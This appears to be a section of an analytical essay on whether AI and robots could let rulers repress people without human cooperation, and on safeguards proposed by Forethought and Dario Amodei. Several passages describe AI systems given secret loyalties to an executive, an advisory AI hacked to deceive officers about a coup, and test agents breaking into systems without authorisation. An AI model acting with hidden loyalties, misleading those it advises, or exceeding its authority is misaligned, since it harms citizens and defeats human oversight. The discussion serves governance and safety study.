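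Loosely organised movements are harder to stop by the method Xu describes, in which police find and arrest the most determined opponents. Thaler notes that these movements can avoid losing their leaders to arrest, although they struggle to turn a victory into lasting change.

Some governments respond to protests by cutting off the internet altogether. Egypt did so for five days from 28 January 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million, or roughly 3% of Egypt's economic output in that time. The estimate left out losses in industries such as tourism and call centres. A ruler who fears being overthrown might still accept that cost.

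The shutdown may have made the street protests harder for Hosni Mubarak to control. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that it helped spread them across Cairo, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The police then had to cover many places at once, and Mubarak sent in the army on the evening of 28 January. But that day was a Friday, and activists had already called for large protests after prayers, so the crowds might have spread anyway.

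Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026 came with massacres, and the streets emptied within days. A shutdown probably helps a ruler most when his forces are willing to shoot while it lasts. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh also cut the internet for several days in July 2024, but army officers still shared their objections two weeks later.

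## The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

The digital tools that governments use today mostly help the police decide whom to arrest, and people still make the arrests. Several writers expect more capable AI to do both jobs. If they are right, a ruler could one day keep repressing a population even after every soldier and official had refused to take part.

### The premises

The argument's main proponents word it differently, but they all rely on something close to these steps:

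1. Mass repression takes four kinds of work: watching people, coercing them, administering the country and producing revenue.
2. Until now people have had to do most of that work. They can refuse, so a ruler has always needed the consent of some of them.
3. AI systems, some of them controlling drones and robots, will become able to do the work instead.
4. Rulers will be able to acquire these systems and make them obey.
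5. A ruler will therefore be able to sustain mass repression without anyone else's consent.

The historical premise is sound as long as "some of them" can mean a small minority. Stalin and the Kims also needed agents, and they found them. The premises about machines are forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers charity, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047. They gave the same chance that it will have automated all occupations by 2116. The two questions are so similar that a gap of 69 years suggests the researchers had no firm view. A ruler also needs only enough machines for the jobs on which his survival depends, not machines that can do every job.

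Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made an early version of the argument in 2016 on the blog Duck of Minerva. Using selectorate theory, she argued that a ruler with autonomous weapons could frighten the members of his winning coalition instead of paying them, because weapons don't need raises and can't change their minds about a policy. In the earlier example, a ruler paid 1,000 supporters $100,000 a year each. With autonomous weapons, he might spend $20 million of that $100 million on machines, pay the supporters very little and threaten any who complain. This could work on supporters who were valuable only because they commanded troops, but it would work less well on a finance minister, who can respond to threats by doing his job badly.

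Roff anticipated the objection that rulers need bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. She accepted that this had probably been true of every regime so far. But all those regimes relied on people to terrorise their populations, so their history doesn't show whether a regime that relied on machines would last.

### A coup, a slow decline or a firmer autocracy

Later writers disagree about how the need for cooperation would end. Forethought's main worry is a sudden coup, which could happen even in an established democracy. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Or the head of an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty to himself, which they would hide until the army had deployed them. Human plotters have to recruit one another, and each person they approach may report them. An executive whose AI systems design their successors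 could have them pass the loyalty on, so he would not need to approach anyone.

Forethought also describes a coup that needs no armed machines. Plotters would hack an AI system that most officers rely on for advice, so that it told them all that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. In the threshold model, this would have the opposite effect to a rumour of mutiny. Ten loyal commanders who would have resisted together would each believe that the other nine had accepted the coup, so none would resist.

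In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that citizens could slowly lose leverage over the state without anyone planning it. States serve their citizens, they argue, partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than civil servants, and because it doesn't take bribes or build up a following of its own. Elections might continue, but a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little by ignoring voters. They compare such a government to states that live on oil income, but the comparison supports their argument less than they suggest, since researchers still disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic.

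Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries most in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* about autocracies that nobody could reform or overthrow. He argues that the need for human agents limits today's autocracies, because people will often go only so far in carrying out inhumane orders. He imagines swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, and systems that read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The Chinese government is first on his list of those who might do this, which also includes democracies and AI companies.

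Amodei offers no historical evidence on how far human agents will go in carrying out repression. The record suggests that they have a limit, but a very high one. Regional chiefs of Stalin's secret police asked for higher quotas of people to shoot, and Iran's forces killed thousands of protesters within days.

These outcomes would take very different amounts of automation. A coup might need a few thousand machines that work for a weekend in one city. To keep an autocracy stable, machines would have to watch, guard, administer and earn money for decades. Citizens could slowly lose their leverage without any armed machines, but only if machines took over much of the economy.

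### Which refusals machines would have removed

Surveillance is the most automated part of repression, but automating it would have prevented few of the famous refusals. East Germany's leaders, for example, had very good information about the public mood in 1989 and made little use of it. Better surveillance software mostly prevents small refusals that nobody records, such as a translator leaving a neighbour's remark out of a report.

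Automated surveillance could matter more because it could make refusal irrelevant. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out what most citizens think. A ruler with that information might arrest enough organisers that he never has to order soldiers to shoot at a crowd.

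Automated coercion would have prevented some of the best-known refusals. The marines in Manila stopped for civilians who stood in front of their vehicles, and army officers in Dhaka told their general they did not want to shoot their compatriots. Armed robots under the ruler's control would not have stopped or objected. Such robots might have made the most difference in Bangladesh, where the police were willing to kill for Sheikh Hasina but were too few.

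Robots might also give the remaining people less reason to refuse. A reader commenting under Roff's article on Duck of Minerva points out that police who send robots have less need to protect themselves from the crowd, so they can rely more on nonlethal force. A movement would then have fewer martyrs, and officers like those in Dhaka would have less to object to.

Other refusals would have happened even if robots had replaced the soldiers and police. In Leipzig nobody in authority gave an order to shoot, and robots would have waited for Egon Krenz to call back, just as the police did. In Manila the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, started the mutiny. If Ferdinand Marcos's robots had taken their orders through the defence ministry, some might have obeyed Enrile.

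How well the machines protect a dictator from insiders therefore depends largely on whether they obey him personally or whoever holds his office. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count. When East Germany's Politburo voted Erich Honecker out, his successor took over both his title and the security forces. Machines built to obey the party's general secretary would also have passed to the successor, protecting the regime but not Honecker, whereas Honecker could have used machines built to obey him personally to arrest the Politburo.

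Automation would have prevented some refusals but not others. In Berlin in 1920, the Reichsbank would not give Wolfgang Kapp money because no authorised official would sign for it. Payment software would have required only the right password, which Kapp's soldiers might have got by threatening one person. In Norway in 1942, software could have taught Vidkun Quisling's curriculum without the teachers, but parents could still have kept their children away from it.

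Software can also block an order by applying its rules. Colonel Kim Moon-sang turned the helicopters away from Seoul in 2024 because nobody would tell him clearly why they were coming. An automated system with the same rules would also have turned them away, and intimidation by a general would have had no effect. But anyone with authority over the system could have quickly changed its rules.

Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack the staff, as Forethought points out. Suppose a tax office can legally audit any of the 200 newspapers and charities that criticise the government, but has enough inspectors for only ten audits a year. With software that did most of an inspector's work, it could audit all 200. Before the software, the shortage of inspectors would have protected the other 190 each year, even if every inspector was willing to obey.

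Refusal would probably stay effective longest in production, because machines would have to run oilfields, power stations and railways. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It adds that robots must improve a great deal before they can match people at every task. In 1978 Iran's oil workers could cut off the shah's main source of revenue because he had nobody to replace them, but a ruler with capable robots could replace such workers. Foreign lenders and customers could still withdraw even if strikes had lost their effect, as Chase Manhattan did when it stopped lending to South Africa.

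### Ten commanders, six of them machines

The ten garrison commanders from the threshold model can illustrate how much of an army a ruler would have to automate. Suppose he replaces six of the ten units with machines that never refuse (the numbers are invented). If holding the capital takes four units, he can do it even if all four remaining human commanders refuse. If it takes seven, he needs at least one of those commanders, and the repression ends if all four refuse.

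A ruler no longer needs his soldiers' cooperation once his automated force is large enough to carry out the repression alone, whatever share of the army it makes up. He could therefore reach that point long before he had replaced all his soldiers.

Machines also protect a ruler when they can do most, but not all, of the work of repression, because fewer people are left who could refuse. The table is based on an assumed 50% chance that each human commander refuses, whatever the others do.

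| Units the ruler needs | Chance that refusals stop him if all ten units are human | Chance if six of the ten are machines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 83% | 6% |
| 9 | 99% | 69% |

A ruler who has ten units and needs seven to stay in power falls if any four of the ten human commanders refuse to obey. If machines replace six of the units, he falls only if all four remaining commanders refuse. The change hurts the opposition further because real commanders watch one another before deciding. A commander who will refuse only after five others have done so will never refuse if he has only three human colleagues.

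If protests spread and the ruler needed seven units instead of four, he would depend on the human commanders again. But he could respond by buying another machine unit, whereas earlier rulers had to find people they trusted.

The example assumes that commanders who refuse go home. If they fought instead, the ruler would need enough machines to defeat four army units, which is much harder than clearing a square. But they might not fight, since in some successful coups other forces have stood aside.

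### The people who run the machines

An automated army would still need engineers, technicians and suppliers, who could also refuse. In selectorate theory's terms, they would be a new and smaller winning coalition. This is a good objection where today's weapons are concerned, since a Ukrainian mission needed a crew of three even with software that coordinates several drones.

A reply in the comment on Duck of Minerva is that robots for riot control might need a lot of human supervision, but the remote operators could still be fewer than the police they replaced. They would work unarmed in a small number of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could manage many of them. Digital records would show if an operator left a robot standing still for ten minutes, whereas a riot policeman can hang back in a confused street without anyone noticing. Stalin's quotas similarly left a record of any police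 chief who shirked.

A smaller coalition doesn't always make a ruler safer, though, because he may be unable to replace the fifty engineers who understand his control system. Like a general whose tanks surround the capital, they have leverage over him, but they have no troops to protect them if the ruler arrests them.

The technicians' power also depends on how long a crisis lasts. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 robots and needs 500, and that 2% of the working robots break down each day. If the technicians went on strike, he would still have about 870 after a week and would have fewer than 500 only after five weeks. The army cleared Tiananmen Square in a night, and most of the killing in Iran in January 2026 seems to have taken two days. A technicians' strike would come too late to stop a short massacre, but it could make holding a country down for years very hard, unless machines could repair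 other machines.

Foreign suppliers have similar power. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. A ruler who imports chips depends on foreign companies somewhat as South Africa depended on foreign banks. But the banks could demand repayment of their loans, whereas chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them.

### Machines that disobey

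A ruler can't be sure that AI systems will do as he says. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during testing. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies to AI that escapes legal and political control.

The risk of malfunction might deter a ruler from automating his army, but it would not protect the population the way human refusal has. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when an order is worse. The officers in Dhaka would presumably have obeyed an order to direct traffic. Malfunctions don't become more likely as orders get worse, and a drone that exceeds its orders may kill people the ruler meant to spare.

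Hackers could also seize the machines or switch them off. Units that run the same software share its weaknesses, so one attack might disable all six machine units in the example. Few protest movements could do this, but a foreign state or a rival inside the regime would have a better chance. The rival might then keep the army for himself, as Egypt's generals kept theirs after Hosni Mubarak fell.

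Designers could also build machines to refuse illegal orders. An AI system trained to obey the law might do this more reliably than a frightened conscript, and it wouldn't have to wait for others to refuse first. Human commanders may have different thresholds for refusing, but copies of one AI system, given the same order and the same information, will usually make the same decision. They could therefore all refuse at once, but they could also all obey an illegal order if someone found wording that led them to classify it as legal.

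But a ruler who plans to repress people is unlikely to choose machines that might refuse his orders. If he writes the laws, machines that follow the law will carry out persecution he has made legal, as Dutch civil servants did under the German occupation. Such machines would be most useful in a democracy that installed them before an aspiring autocrat took office.

### Tools for the other side

Protesters will have AI too, and they have used earlier digital tools well. Young Nepalis, for example, debated their next leader on Discord. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition between AI companies might keep giving the public better systems, which would help spread power more evenly. Amodei disputes this kind of hope, arguing that only comparably powerful AI could defend people against a government's AI, and that populations won't have it. Even if several states had equally strong systems and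 none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people.

Amodei is probably right that protesters could not match a government's drones, but unarmed crowds have never won by matching the army's weapons. Tools that help people organise will stay useful as long as a ruler depends on some human agents, because a larger movement can strain his forces and give wavering agents more reason to leave. If his machines are enough without human agents, protesters can lose even if they win over everyone else in the country.

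Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post, recommends secure communications and tools for checking where information comes from. It says these would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but could matter a lot if a government was slowly weakening the checks on its power. It also warns that plotters could use the same privacy tools to hide.

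### Rulers who already have obedient people

Iran's leaders didn't need robots to carry out the massacres of January 2026, so mass repression doesn't require AI. But AI could still make a large difference, because even a ruler with loyal forces runs some risk in each crisis that they will disobey. In the earlier example, forces with a 90% chance of obeying each time gave a regime a 66% chance of surviving four waves of protest. If machines raised the chance of obedience to 99%, the regime's chance of survival would rise to 96%.

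The difference would be larger for a ruler whose forces were less loyal. If they had a 60% chance of obeying each time, he would survive four waves only 13% of the time, and machines that raised the chance of obedience to 99% would make him as safe as the ruler with loyal forces. The shah had no time to build a more loyal force in the autumn of 1978, but he might have had the money to buy suitable machines if they had existed and someone had been willing to sell them.

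### Rules for the machines

Forethought proposes that military AI systems should refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. Current systems only follow instructions and leave legal questions to their human operators. The main difficulty is deciding how a system should interpret the law when it is unclear. Forethought considers three methods, each of which could be dangerous:

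- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could follow the ruling that it expects a court or committee to make, but then the committee could use the machines to seize power.
- It could decide for itself which reading is reasonable, but someone might find a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

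Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test AI systems beforehand on a huge number of unusual cases. South Korea's 2024 martial law declaration would be a good case to include. The constitution allowed the president to declare martial law in some emergencies, so a system told to "occupy the National Assembly" would have had about an hour to work out that the order was illegal even if the declaration was legal.

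A simpler rule would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, so the ruler would still need their consent. Forethought offers this idea tentatively, because borderline cases could be dangerous. For example, a government might say that protesters were foreign agents, or convert ordinary robots into weapons. A later Forethought post suggests geofencing, software that stops a weapon from working in certain places. This would restrain a ruler only if he could not order someone to change the restricted areas.

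### People who can still say no

Other proposals would make rulers still need people's cooperation to use autonomous weapons. One would let each officer command only a small group of these weapons, so a general would have to persuade many officers to pass on his orders. Another would require several officials to approve large operations, and perhaps let a judge veto them. Amodei also worries about too few "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee these weapons.

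If ten officers each commanded one machine unit, ten people could still refuse the ruler's orders, as in the earlier example of ten battalions. But the 5,000 soldiers in those battalions, who could also refuse or shirk, would be gone. The ruler might also be able to choose the officers. If an order needs approval from three of five officials, and each has a 30% chance of approving an illegal one, an illegal order will pass about 16% of the time, compared with 30% if one official decides. If the ruler replaces all five with loyalists who each approve 90% of illegal orders, it will pass about 99% of the time. Requiring several approvals therefore protects people only if someone other than the ruler appoints and dismisses the officials.

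The same is true of civilian posts. A government could keep people in charge of arrests, airspace and elections, and Forethought is especially worried about loyal AI systems replacing electoral commission staff. But an official needs enough time and information to judge an order, and some protection if he refuses it. If software sends him 500 arrest warrants to approve in an eight-hour day, he has less than a minute for each. He will probably approve nearly all of them, and the ruler can then say that a human made the decision.

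Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, mainly to guard against secret loyalties. If a company that supplied two of ten units had made them secretly loyal to its chief executive, he would control only those two. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, since a secret loyalty in one developer's system could otherwise affect all ten units. But using several suppliers doesn't protect against AI that is openly loyal to a ruler. If all ten units obey the president, he controls all ten regardless of who supplied them.

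An off-switch that worked independently of the AI could stop the machines during a coup, but its value would depend on who held it. A president could use it to shut down machines that disobeyed his orders, while parliament could use it to shut down machines the president was using to seize power, provided he had not already arrested its members.

In its later post, Forethought puts more weight on oversight. It proposes that governments keep full records of how they use AI, that software report suspicious activity to courts or legislative committees, and that whistleblowers be free to speak to Congress. AI systems should be easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically. But contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping data on government use, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check that use themselves. Records also can't stop a massacre, though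 officers might hesitate if they expected a court to read them later.

Employees of AI companies could also refuse. The post proposes that researchers pledge to boycott certain uses of their work, and it compares them to the Manhattan Project scientists who helped found the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. AI researchers' high salaries suggest that they would be hard to replace. But they would lose this bargaining power if AI took over AI research, and that could happen before machines could replace soldiers.

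### Whether a ruler could remove the safeguards

A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove the safeguards against it, and some would be easy to remove. According to the later post, the only US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time. The post recommends that Congress put limits into law, and suggests using the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year.

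Forethought gives two main reasons to think that safeguards would still help. A leader acting alone can't change some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. And many people who would take power if it were easy might never try if it were difficult. That seems plausible, although a president who controls the police may be able to put a lot of pressure on a company that refuses to change its contract.

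Forethought designed these safeguards for democracies. A government that already rules by force has little reason to adopt them. To protect people living under such governments, Amodei relies on outside pressure. He wants democracies to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. His company competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in some of these measures. That is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. Export controls could delay an automated police force, but the Chinese government would still have about two million human police officers.
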